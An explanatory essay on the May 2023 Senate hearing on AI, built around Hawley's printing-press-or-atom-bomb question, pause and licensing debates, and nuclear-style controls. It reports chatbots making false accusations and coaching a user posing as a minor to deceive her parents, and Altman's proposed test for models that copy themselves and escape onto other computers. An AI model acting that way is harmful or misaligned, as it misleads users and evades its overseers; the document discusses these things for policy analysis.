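# Josh Hawley's question: will AI be like the printing press or the atom bomb?

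## The hearing and what Hawley asked

On May 16, 2023, at a US Senate hearing on artificial intelligence, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether the new technology would be like the printing press or the atom bomb. He was talking about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request, and particularly about large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released its chatbot ChatGPT about six months before the hearing and GPT-4, a more capable language model, two months before.

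The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence." Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Hawley was the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. The official printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators in attendance, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI." The Senate had taken up AI before, and Alex Padilla of California was going back and forth that day between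 this hearing and another on the government's own use of AI.

Blumenthal began the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. ChatGPT had written the words, and voice-cloning software trained on his speeches had produced the audio. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

Senators expressed regret about social media throughout the session. Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice with social media companies and "failed to seize that moment." Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, pointed to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and said he did not want to repeat the mistake. Lindsey Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company about an app that bullies are using against her child, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. So Hawley's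 colleagues had in mind a recent technology that gave everybody a voice and that they wished they had regulated sooner.

### The opening statement

Before asking his question, Hawley said that nobody could have held this hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness." He said a researcher in psychiatry had told him the night before that generative AI was at least comparable to the invention of the internet, and perhaps far more significant.

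Hawley then gave two historical cases that AI might resemble. He said the printing press "diffused knowledge and power and learning widely across the landscape," empowered ordinary people, and led to greater flourishing and, "above all, to greater liberty." The atom bomb was also a huge breakthrough, he said, but its terrible consequences "continue to haunt us to this day." He said he did not know which one AI would resemble and did not think anyone in the room knew, because "the answer has not yet been written." To a certain extent, he said, it was up to the senators and the American people to write it.

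With that last step Hawley moved from what a technology would do to what a country would do with it. He wanted Americans to use AI for their own good and liberty, "not for the power of the few." That fear does not quite fit the comparison to the atom bomb, because a technology that serves the few might kill nobody and still leave everyone else with less say over their lives.

Hawley closed with Carl Jung, the Swiss psychologist. He said Jung had observed at the beginning of the last century that our capacity for technological revolution "had far outpaced our ethical and moral ability" to handle what we made. Hawley added that the twentieth century had largely proved Jung right. He gave no source and was evidently paraphrasing. Carl Jung Depth Psychology (2020), a blog that collects Jung's sayings, has a similar line, "knowing more demands a corresponding development of morality," and credits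 it to the second volume of Jung's letters, which covers 1951 to 1961. The remarks in the Jungian Center's *Jung on Modern Technology* are dated 1936, 1949 and 1958, also well after the beginning of the century. If Hawley had the letter in mind, Jung wrote it after two world wars and Hiroshima, so he was not predicting the century's disasters.

Hawley posed the comparison as a rhetorical question in his opening statement. In his two later rounds of questions, he never asked a witness to choose between the press and the bomb. In the first round he asked about language models that predict public opinion and systems that learn what holds each person's attention. In the second he asked about a six-month pause in AI development and about letting people sue AI companies. His staff do not seem to have considered the comparison the main point either. The same-day press release from Hawley's office,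 *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), quoted his closing words about balancing innovation with moral responsibility but mentioned neither the press nor the bomb.

### Three questions in one

Hawley's question combines three separate ones: how large the change will be, whether power will spread or concentrate, and whether the results will be good. He describes the printing press as an enormous change that spread power and did good. The atom bomb was also an enormous change, but it did terrible harm, and a few governments have kept its power to themselves.

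The size of the change does not distinguish the press from the bomb. Durbin, who spoke next, raised size separately, asking whether AI was a "quantitative change in technology or a qualitative change." Someone could be sure of the answer to that and still not know whether AI will be more like the press or the bomb.

Whether a technology spreads power and whether it does good are harder to separate, and Hawley treated them as one question. The printing press spread power, and liberty followed. But a technology can spread very widely and still do a great deal of harm. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey brought up the automobile, which rid New York City of its horse-manure crisis but also brought highway deaths and an emissions problem. Those harms came from millions of ordinary people driving, not from a small group that held the power.

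Power can also spread and concentrate at the same time. Booker said he believed in technology's democratizing potential but had "seen the promise of that fail, time and time again," and he worried that AI would be "very centralized to a few players who already control so much." A sixteenth-century printer who bought a press controlled the machine, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT depends on OpenAI's computers and rules, even if the answers help them. The number of people using AI suggests that it is spreading power about as fast as anything ever has, but only a few companies can build the leading models, which suggests that it is also concentrating power.

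### What the printing press did

Many others share Hawley's optimistic view of print. *Gutenberg's message to the AI era*, a 2024 Brookings commentary, credits cheap printing with freeing information from "the priestly and powerful." That is a reasonable summary of five centuries, but it leaves out how long the benefits took and what happened in the meantime.

*We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023), published two weeks after the hearing, treats print as a series of inventions. Ada Palmer is a historian at the University of Chicago who works on censorship and the history of the book. She describes bulky Bibles in 1450, slim pocket books forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. By 1517, Martin Luther's attack on the Church could appear in print in London seventeen days after he released it in Wittenberg. In a 2026 interview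 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Palmer attributes most of the upheaval to pamphlets, which were quicker to make than books and much harder to censor. Gutenberg went bankrupt in the 1450s. Printing took off once it reached Venice, where ship captains could carry copies to dozens of cities.

An observer in 1455 could not have guessed any of this by looking at the press. Later authorities did not do much better. According to the podcast, officials who raided an underground bookshop in eighteenth-century France let books by Voltaire and Rousseau pass but were enraged by some theological treatises on the Trinity. Hawley's admission that nobody in the room knew the answer to his question seems to be the soundest part of his statement.

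The press did harm early on, and through the same channels as it did good. Printed manuals on demonology spread a new theory of witchcraft beyond a small circle of theologians and inquisitors and helped set off waves of witch trials across Europe. Printers sold propaganda to every side in the wars of religion. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay that is hopeful about AI and accepts the comparison with print "to a point," quotes the French philosopher Condorcet, who wrote that no other period was so disfigured by acts of "atrocious cruelty." In *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, Eisenstein (2011), one of the best-known historians of printing, traces five centuries of mixed feelings about the press. Her chapter on the years after Luther is titled "civil war in Christendom." Some early observers, she recounts, took the press for black magic, and people long confused Gutenberg's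 business partner Johann Fust with Doctor Faustus.

Print did not empower everyone equally, either. *Critiquing AI from a Religious History of the Printing Press (2026)*, a conference paper, describes eighteenth-century critics who complained that booksellers, printers and missionaries promoted print as universal when it really benefited Anglo-American Protestants.

Three months after the hearing, Samuel Hammond, a writer on technology and government, drew a warning from the comparison with print. His essay series, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), takes its title from Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state and starts from the English Civil War. Printing was nearly two centuries old when the war broke out in 1642, but the output of books was only then starting to grow quickly. As censorship failed, Puritans and other dissenters could find one another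 and organize against the Church, while Parliament was challenging the Crown. Within a few years the English had killed one another in large numbers and executed their king. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, which is a little late. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced them, in 1641, and in 1643 it was trying to bring licensing back. If anything, the earlier date helps his argument, because it puts the flood of pamphlets before the war.

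Hammond explains the mechanism with an imaginary invention, cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothing. A wearer could spot a friend's tumor in time, but everyone would lose their privacy overnight. People could get used to this, line their houses to block the glasses, or have the state police their use. In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, he argues that wherever people can easily harm one another like this, the result is usually civil conflict or a harsh enforcement regime. Hammond therefore thinks the wide spread of power can itself destroy liberty, by breaking governments or frightening them into a crackdown, whereas Hawley had assumed that it leads to liberty.

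They agree about the outcome, as Hammond also credits print with making modern liberal institutions possible, "but only after a bloody dialectic." In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he traced property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom to the stronger states that print helped build. His working assumption in the third Foundation for American Innovation essay is that putting powerful AI in everyone's hands will be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press."

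The English case is limited evidence. Hammond himself calls the war's immediate causes "complex and manifold," and the English were also fighting over religion, taxes and the powers of the king. It is much safer to claim that print made the conflict easier to organize than that print caused it. Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won't be easy*, a newsletter article from September 2023, praises Hammond's history but disputes his forecast of private walled cities and a crumbling federal government, arguing that rich democracies have far more inertia than technology enthusiasts tend to assume.

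Still, the harms that worried Hawley look a lot like the harms of print. Near the end of the hearing he read out a list of what generative AI might do: destroy jobs, invade privacy, manipulate people's behavior and opinions, and degrade free elections. Apart from the job losses, these are harms of an information technology, and the complaint about opinions would have been familiar to a seventeenth-century bishop.

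Hawley's defenders reply that he had only a few minutes at the start of a hearing and was naming an outcome he hoped for, not writing a history of print. They say everyone understood him to mean that more people would have knowledge and be freer than before. Altman used the press the same way shortly afterward, as a "moment" to work toward. The hope isn't naive, either. Palmer grants that many moments of the print revolution were "terrifying as well as good," but she still holds that giving more people the means of expression "always aids the democratization of power."

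The reply seems right about what Hawley meant, but it makes his question much narrower. If the printing press just stands for a good result and the atom bomb for a terrible one, he was asking whether AI will turn out well, and the history of printing has no bearing on the answer. Anyone who does want to learn from that history has to consider the wars as well as the liberty, and people who lived through the first two centuries of printing experienced more war than liberty.

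Hawley also claimed that how AI turns out is partly up to Americans. Palmer agrees. She expects the AI revolution to move faster than Gutenberg's, but she thinks people now know how to build safety nets for those it hurts, which Gutenberg's contemporaries did not. The newsletter Understanding AI is more doubtful. It points out that it took thousands of pamphlets together to bring down a government, and argues that when millions of people each hold a little of the power, lawmakers can neither predict the result nor do much to change it. Even if someone could have gone back to 2001 to warn George W. Bush about social media, the newsletter doubts that Congress could have passed a law that would have prevented what followed.

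## How the three witnesses answered

Altman gave the first opening statement, a few minutes after Hawley finished, and Montgomery and Marcus followed. Only Altman mentioned the printing press, and none of the three named the atom bomb. Readers have to infer what Montgomery and Marcus thought of Hawley's question from their remarks on other subjects.

### Altman

Altman mentioned the printing press within his first minute or so. He said people loved OpenAI's technology and "we think it can be a printing press moment." He immediately added the condition that "we have to work together to make it so."

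As an answer to Hawley, this is hopeful but guarded. Altman said "can be," which is weaker than "will be," and he made the good outcome depend on cooperation, much as Hawley had just said that the outcome was partly up to Americans. Altman did not say what AI would resemble if people failed to cooperate. CNN (2023) kept the condition, describing a potential "printing press moment" that required safeguards. Down To Earth's *‘If AI goes wrong, it can go quite wrong’* placed Altman's line straight after Hawley's question, under the heading "An atom bomb or printing press," as though Altman had been replying to him.

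Altman probably came to the hearing with the printing press comparison already in his papers. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), cites former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers for the view that ChatGPT and similar tools could matter as much as "the printing press, electricity, or even the wheel or fire." Summers had been speaking on Bloomberg television on December 9, 2022, nine days after ChatGPT came out. A short summary of the interview from the Harvard Kennedy School (2022) mentions only the wheel and fire. Summers later joined OpenAI's board, and Bloomberg (2023) described him as a new member in December 2023.

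The written statement appears to date from the middle of May, although OpenAI's copy is headed "Submitted: June 22, 2023," more than five weeks after the hearing. The June date would put the Summers passage after Hawley's question. But June 22 is also the date on Altman's letter answering the senators' follow-up questions, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), and OpenAI's page links to those answers, so the heading probably belongs to the later submission. In the statement, Altman says he discussed AI with the President "earlier this month," meaning a White House meeting in early May, and the footnotes give access dates of May 14 and 15, the two days before the hearing, for various web pages.

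So Altman's staff had almost certainly put the printing press into the written text before Hawley spoke. It is harder to tell whether Altman had also planned to say the line aloud or was replying to Hawley. The phrase "printing press moment" does not appear in the written version, and he did respond to senators' remarks elsewhere, telling Blumenthal "as you mentioned" when he agreed that companies had responsibilities of their own.

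The difference matters because Summers and Hawley used the press for different purposes. Summers listed it with electricity and fire to show how large AI's effects could be. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, used it the same way late in the hearing. He remarked that everyone said AI could be transformative, "as much as the printing press," then immediately said that nobody knew what would happen. If Altman was only borrowing from Summers, he meant that AI would have very large effects. But his condition that people work together suggests he meant more than that, since people hardly need to work together for a technology to have large effects.

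Altman was less clear about whether AI would spread power, as Hawley had said the press did. He told Booker it was important to put AI "in the hands of a lot of people," and pointed to the many small companies building products on OpenAI's models. But he expected that only a few companies could afford to train the most advanced models. He saw danger in that, but also some benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. Governments can keep track of nuclear weapons partly because so few countries have them, so that part of his answer fits the bomb better than the press.

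### Montgomery

Montgomery told the senators that "at its core, AI is just a tool, and tools can serve different purposes." Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), compares AI to a wrench, an analogy she left out of her speech. A wrench can be used to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for those products depend mainly on how people use them, not on the wrench. From this she drew IBM's policy of "precision regulation," which means regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. The rules would be light for a chatbot that recommends restaurants and strict for a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job.

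If Montgomery is right, Hawley's question about what kind of innovation AI would be has no single answer, because the same model can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. She did not make this point to him, and she had not written her remarks with his question in mind. The Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for ‘precision regulation’ of artificial intelligence* had already quoted them from an advance copy before the hearing.

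Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii identified a weakness in regulating AI by its uses. She told Montgomery that someone can ask an AI system for a joke and then ask the same system for something like election fraud, and she did not see how rules about uses would separate the two requests. Her time ran out before Montgomery could respond. Another difficulty is that some things, such as plutonium, are so dangerous that governments control who may have them instead of waiting to see how buyers use them. Calling AI a tool leaves open whether it is more like a wrench or plutonium, which is close to what Hawley was asking.

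Montgomery, too, sometimes treated AI as more than an ordinary tool. In her written statement, she called the technology "too powerful" for companies to handle irresponsibly and said it was not "some fun experiment" to conduct on society. When Graham asked whether it was transformative, she said "absolutely." But she thought people had today's systems under control. She worried about companies hiding their use of AI, biased decisions on credit and hiring, and especially misinformation around elections.

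Montgomery and Altman both used the word "tool"; Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature." But they disagreed about whether the most powerful models needed their own rules, regardless of what people used them for.

### Marcus

Marcus came closest of the three to admitting, as Hawley did, that he didn't know the answer. "There are benefits," he said, "but we don't yet know whether they will outweigh the risks."

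But Marcus was much gloomier than Hawley about the systems already in use. He said AI developers had built machines that were "like bulls in a china shop: powerful, reckless, and difficult to control." He expected these systems to produce persuasive lies on a scale nobody had seen before, and said "democracy itself is threatened." He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another chatbot advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could go away with a 31-year-old man.

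Blumenthal opened the questioning by saying that some people might call AI "more like a bomb in a china shop, not a bull." He cited Hawley on historical precedents, naming the atomic era but not the printing press. He also named the Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA, which Hawley had not mentioned. He then asked about testing AI and labeling it the way companies label food, and neither Marcus nor anyone else discussed the bomb comparison.

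A bull in a china shop was a better comparison than a bomb for most of what Marcus had described. A bull breaks the china because it is in the wrong place and nobody can steer it, while a bomb does what its makers intended. Marcus complained that current systems made things up and that "even their makers don't entirely understand how they work." Making the systems more reliable and testing them before release would ease that problem, whereas making a bomb more reliable only makes it more dangerous. But Marcus also expected foreigners to use AI against American elections and insiders to use it to manipulate markets, and more reliable systems would not stop them.

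Marcus blamed the companies at least as much as the machines. TIME published his speech as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech* (Marcus, 2023). He said OpenAI had promised in its original mission statement to work free of any need for financial return, and seven years later was "largely beholden to Microsoft." Later he warned Booker of "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy," in which a few companies influence what people believe and outsiders do not know what data those companies use. His warning adds detail to Hawley's fear about "the power of the few," but it describes something like a press, which reaches everybody while a handful of owners decide what it prints.

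### Altman's worst fear

Early in the questioning, Blumenthal tested Altman's optimism by quoting his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

The sentence was plainly about survival, and nothing else said at the hearing came closer to describing AI as something like the bomb, or worse. Altman did not correct Blumenthal and talked about employment. He predicted that GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs and that better ones would replace them. He saw the history of technology as "one long technological revolution," in which people keep finding more ambitious things to do.

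Marcus began by disagreeing about jobs. He said new technologies had always brought new professions, but past performance was no guarantee, and "I think this one's going to be different." The same objection applies to comparing AI with the printing press or the atom bomb, which also assumes the past is a guide. Marcus then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is."

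Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fears were that "the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world." He said it could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He said this was a big part of why he had come to the hearing.

Altman's answer was franker than his first but still vague. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he never defended or retracted the sentence about humanity's existence. He was more specific about an hour later, when Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which abilities should bring a model under stricter rules. Altman suggested the ability to change people's beliefs or behavior, and the ability to help create "novel biological agents." The first is a danger of the printing press and the second is much closer to a danger of the bomb, so he evidently had outcomes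 other than his "printing press moment" in mind.

Marcus, who had pressed Altman, said near the end that he could see, sitting next to him, a sincerity about these fears that did not come across on television.

### The six-month pause

Hawley came closest to polling the witnesses in his second round of questions, when he asked about an open letter from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, had published the letter, which asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hawley described it as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk," for a moratorium on any further AI development, and asked the witnesses whether those leaders were right.

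Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him. He said that about 27,000 people had signed by then, and that they wanted to hold back only systems like a future GPT-5 while supporting more research on safe and trustworthy AI. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed the six-month pause, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally." He wanted to delay public release until developers could make a good case that a system was safe. He worried about companies giving a product to about 100 million people without any outside review.

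Altman thought the letter's whole approach was wrong. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start within six months. Those plans roughly matched what the signers had asked for. Altman preferred audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, to a fixed-length pause. "Do we pause for another six?" he asked. He did expect that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, "but we don't see that yet." Hawley asked sharply whether that meant he was comfortable with everything they had discussed. Altman said he meant only that OpenAI had no reason to avoid training the next model.

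Montgomery wanted to "use the time to prioritize ethics and responsible technology" instead of pausing. When Hawley suggested that a pause might help with that, she said she was not sure how practical one would be. She had rejected a six-month pause in her written statement, then softened this in her opening speech to a line about not slamming the brakes on innovation.

A few minutes later Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not stop, and Booker said nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed with Booker. He had signed the pause letter "to call attention to how serious the problems were" and to get developers to work harder on trustworthy AI instead of scaling up something "we already know to be unreliable." He again distinguished research, which he thought had to continue, from release on a huge scale. A company that started with a million or ten million users, he said, might find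 the problems while it could still fix them.

Surprisingly, Marcus, the critic who had signed the letter, worried mainly about distribution, which is how a printing press causes harm. Altman, who had hoped for a printing press moment, allowed that a company might someday create something dangerous just by training a model, before anyone outside had used it, which is much more like building a bomb. Neither man drew the comparison himself, and Altman was talking about future systems while Marcus was talking mostly about those of 2023.

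| Witness | Nearest statement to an answer | Main fear | View on a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI "can be a printing press moment" if people work together | The industry could "cause significant harm to the world" | Against; prefers audits and safety standards, but would stop for a specific danger |
| Montgomery | AI is "just a tool" | Misinformation, especially around elections | Against; doubts that it is practical |
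| Marcus | Nobody yet knows whether the benefits will outweigh the risks | Persuasive lies on a huge scale that threaten democracy | Signed the letter, but wants to delay mass release, not research |

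## How the atom bomb comparison became a case for licensing AI

Lindsey Graham returned to Hawley's atom bomb comparison when he questioned the witnesses. He said laws, lawsuits and agencies were time-tested ways to protect people from a harmful product. The bomb had "put a cloud over humanity," he said, but nuclear reactors might help the world deal with climate change. He then pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency for civilian reactors, and asked whether AI companies should need a license too.

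### From a bomb to a power plant

Graham used "license" to mean government permission to build an AI tool, and an agency could revoke that permission. Altman said yes and added that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then asked all three witnesses whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee AI. Altman said his company would be enthusiastic, and Marcus said "Absolutely." Montgomery wanted to build on existing regulators, and Graham kept interrupting her. "So, IBM says we don't need an agency," he said. "Interesting." When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes."

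Montgomery was less opposed than that exchange made her sound. She told Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that she did not want creating an agency to delay rules for present dangers. When Booker described the federal agencies that regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine AI needing a specialized one, she said, "Oh, absolutely." Still, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) exaggerated when it wrote, in the summary of a memo circulated the same day, that the witnesses had advocated licensing. The memo's notes record Montgomery saying that she did not think an agency was necessary.

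Licensing models and regulating uses also place the burden on different people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that rules about models fall mainly on developers, while rules about uses leave developers freer to experiment. It adds that regulating uses, as IBM proposed, can be much more onerous than regulating models.

Peter Welch repeated the comparison toward the end of the hearing. "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license," he said, and added that nobody should build an AI system without a license and independent testing. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) later credited Altman with suggesting a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, but Graham named the commission at the hearing and Altman agreed with him.

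By then the senators had moved from Hawley's question about what AI would do to people's lives and liberty to Graham's question about who should need permission to build it. The US government does not license atom bombs. It owns all the American ones and tries to stop other countries from getting any. It licenses nuclear power plants because it wants people to have the electricity without the accidents. When the senators talked about reactors, they assumed that AI was worth having and that careful builders could make it safe, which was much of what Hawley had said nobody knew.

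Graham had a reason to switch the comparison from the bomb to the nuclear reactor. Both came from the work of physicists, but the Senate can do more about permits than about the fate of a civilization. A reactor is also a better comparison for a product that millions of people use at work. But an agency can license reactors because engineers broadly agree on how they fail and how to prevent it, whereas Marcus had just told the senators that even the makers of AI systems did not entirely understand them.

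The nuclear comparison also contributed less to the case for licensing than it seems to have. Altman had proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" in his opening statement, before anyone mentioned nuclear reactors. Graham himself soon switched his example to ladders, which have to meet certain standards and whose makers a customer can sue, and the argument worked about as well. Welch cited the commissions that Congress had created for railroads and Wall Street.

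Hawley's other comparison, the printing press, points against licensing. Governments have licensed presses too, and England used its licenses to censor in the 1640s. Anyone who thinks of a language model as a kind of press will see a proposal to license it as similar censorship, an objection nobody raises to reactor permits. American courts might agree. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the Constitution could leave model licensing open to legal challenge, partly because the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs.

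### What would need a license

Ossoff asked Altman what a licensing law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. Congress or an agency would set it and keep adjusting it, lowering it as developers found more efficient methods. Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, though he thought this would be harder to write. Startups, researchers and open-source developers could work under lighter rules if their models fell below either threshold.

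A regulator can measure computing power before anyone trains a model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The regulator's main concern is dangerous abilities, and developers often cannot be sure which ones a model has until they have built and tested it. So a trigger based on abilities works better for a license to release a model than for a license to build one. With a reactor, by contrast, the commission can examine the plans before construction starts.

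Altman gave Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana a fuller proposal, in which a new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. The agency would set tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether the model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would check the results.

Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover something as vast as AI. Altman told her that he wanted licensing for abilities that might emerge on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He did not want it for the abilities that models already had in 2023.

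Marcus wanted controls sooner, modeled on drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration requires a company to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before the company can sell it. Marcus suggested that AI developers make a similar case to outside scientists before a mass release, and he wanted an agency that could recall products afterward. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. Developers outside OpenAI built it within weeks of an OpenAI release that made it possible. Auto-GPT might well not have needed a license under Altman's plan, which had lighter rules for small developers.

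### An agency for the world

Durbin had found a weakness in the nuclear comparison before Graham took it up. He set the nuclear examples aside because the American government had been involved with nuclear technology "from day one," whereas AI was an innovation that "doesn't necessarily have a boundary." Congress might create a great American agency, he said, but it would have no power over what arrived from abroad.

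The history supports Durbin. In 1946 Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly, and in 1954 it began to let private companies own reactors under license. The reactor license loosened the government's control, whereas an AI license would have to impose control on companies that were already selling their products around the world.

Altman admitted to Durbin that a call for global rules sounded naive, but said, "We've done it before with the IAEA." The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programs and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Altman argued that the US could set standards that other countries would have to join, because the most advanced models need specialized chips, the supply of competitive chips is limited, and the US has power over the companies involved.

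The IAEA has worked as well as it has because of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. The inspectors keep accounts of each country's nuclear material and check those accounts with seals, cameras and site visits. Altman did not tell Durbin what other countries would get for accepting American standards, although access to chips is the obvious candidate.

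In his opening statement, Marcus said the world might eventually need an organization like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, that was "global, international, and neutral" but worked on AI safety. CERN runs experiments and regulates no one, but Durbin took it for an arbiter of nuclear research. Marcus also wanted an international agency to regulate AI. He thought companies might welcome one, since the alternative could be training a separate model for each of 190 countries. When Durbin asked how such an agency would get its authority, Marcus said the question was "probably over my pay grade."

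Coons suggested a more modest precedent, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has given governments a shared account of the science even when they disagree about what to do. A similar panel for AI would have been easier to set up than an inspectorate, but it would not have stopped anyone from building AI systems. Graham worried about China, and told Altman that without doing something about Chinese AI research, "you'll never quite get this right." Altman agreed that some controls had to have global effect, but said they did not have to come from a world organization.

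### Capture, and Hawley's alternative

When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China pulled ahead. He said it might also impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should supervise. He said the government might appear to be doing something while "we just keep out the little players."

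Altman's threshold was partly an answer to this, because small developers would fall below it. He told Welch the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. The exemption would help a startup until it grew large enough to compete with them. It would then need a license from an agency the incumbents had been dealing with for years. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations for other people. Letting a company recommend its own regulators makes regulatory capture more likely, even if the company means well.

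Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was more worried that a new agency would be too weak. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them." He thought government regulation had five failures for every success, and his examples included the IAEA, which Altman had cited as a precedent.

Hawley had the strongest doubts about agencies. "They usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," he said, calling this the history of the past hundred years. He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and proposed a federal private right of action, which would let people harmed by generative AI sue, individually or in class actions, without waiting for the government. His examples were people given false medical or election information. He later pursued the idea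 in legislation.

Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley said that no federal law guaranteed that right for harm from generative AI. Marcus said lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow for many of the dangers they had discussed. Hawley asked whether he really thought they would be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways they would, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and wondered how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

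Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits. His better objection was that existing law had gaps. If a foreign government produced billions of pieces of misinformation, it would be hard to say which law applied to all of it, and hard for any one voter to prove an injury. Montgomery pointed out that some law already worked. A company that discriminates in hiring because it relied too heavily on an AI tool is as responsible as it would be if a person had made the decision.

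Hawley's plan has advantages over a license. An industry cannot capture every jury, and nobody has to predict which models will turn out to be dangerous. But courts act mostly after the harm, when there is a victim to compensate and a company that can pay. This suits the kind of harm a printer might do, such as a false medical answer or a ruined reputation. It would be useless against harm like that of an atom bomb, the comparison Hawley himself had raised.

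### Whether AI has anything like uranium

Altman's answer to Durbin depends on chips limiting who can build AI, the way enriched uranium and plutonium limit who can build nuclear weapons. A country cannot build a bomb without one of those materials, and both are scarce and hard to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities: advanced chips are expensive, inspectors can count them, and only a few companies can make them. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at the border will not find them.

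Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend nuclear-style controls at length in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They set aside the comparison with the printing press because it misses the "grave national security implications" of AI. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium."

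In practice, anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a license, naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. The chips themselves could report their approximate location and shut down if they were taken into an unauthorized country. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power developers use on a model and its benchmark scores. They compare this to the way the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield.

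This license covers the sale of chips, whereas Graham wanted one for building or releasing models. Hendrycks and colleagues also return to comparing AI with the atom bomb rather than with a nuclear power plant. They expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, much as the fear of retaliation has deterred nuclear attacks.

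Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue against this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count licenses for powerful models as a form of nonproliferation, along with chip controls and bans on open models. They doubt that governments can enforce any of these measures, because the knowledge is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious people can ignore a licensing rule. They also think successful enforcement would create new dangers. If a few licensed companies supplied everyone, one flaw could affect thousands of products at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This extends Marcus's worry about the little players, since the public would lose security as well as competition.

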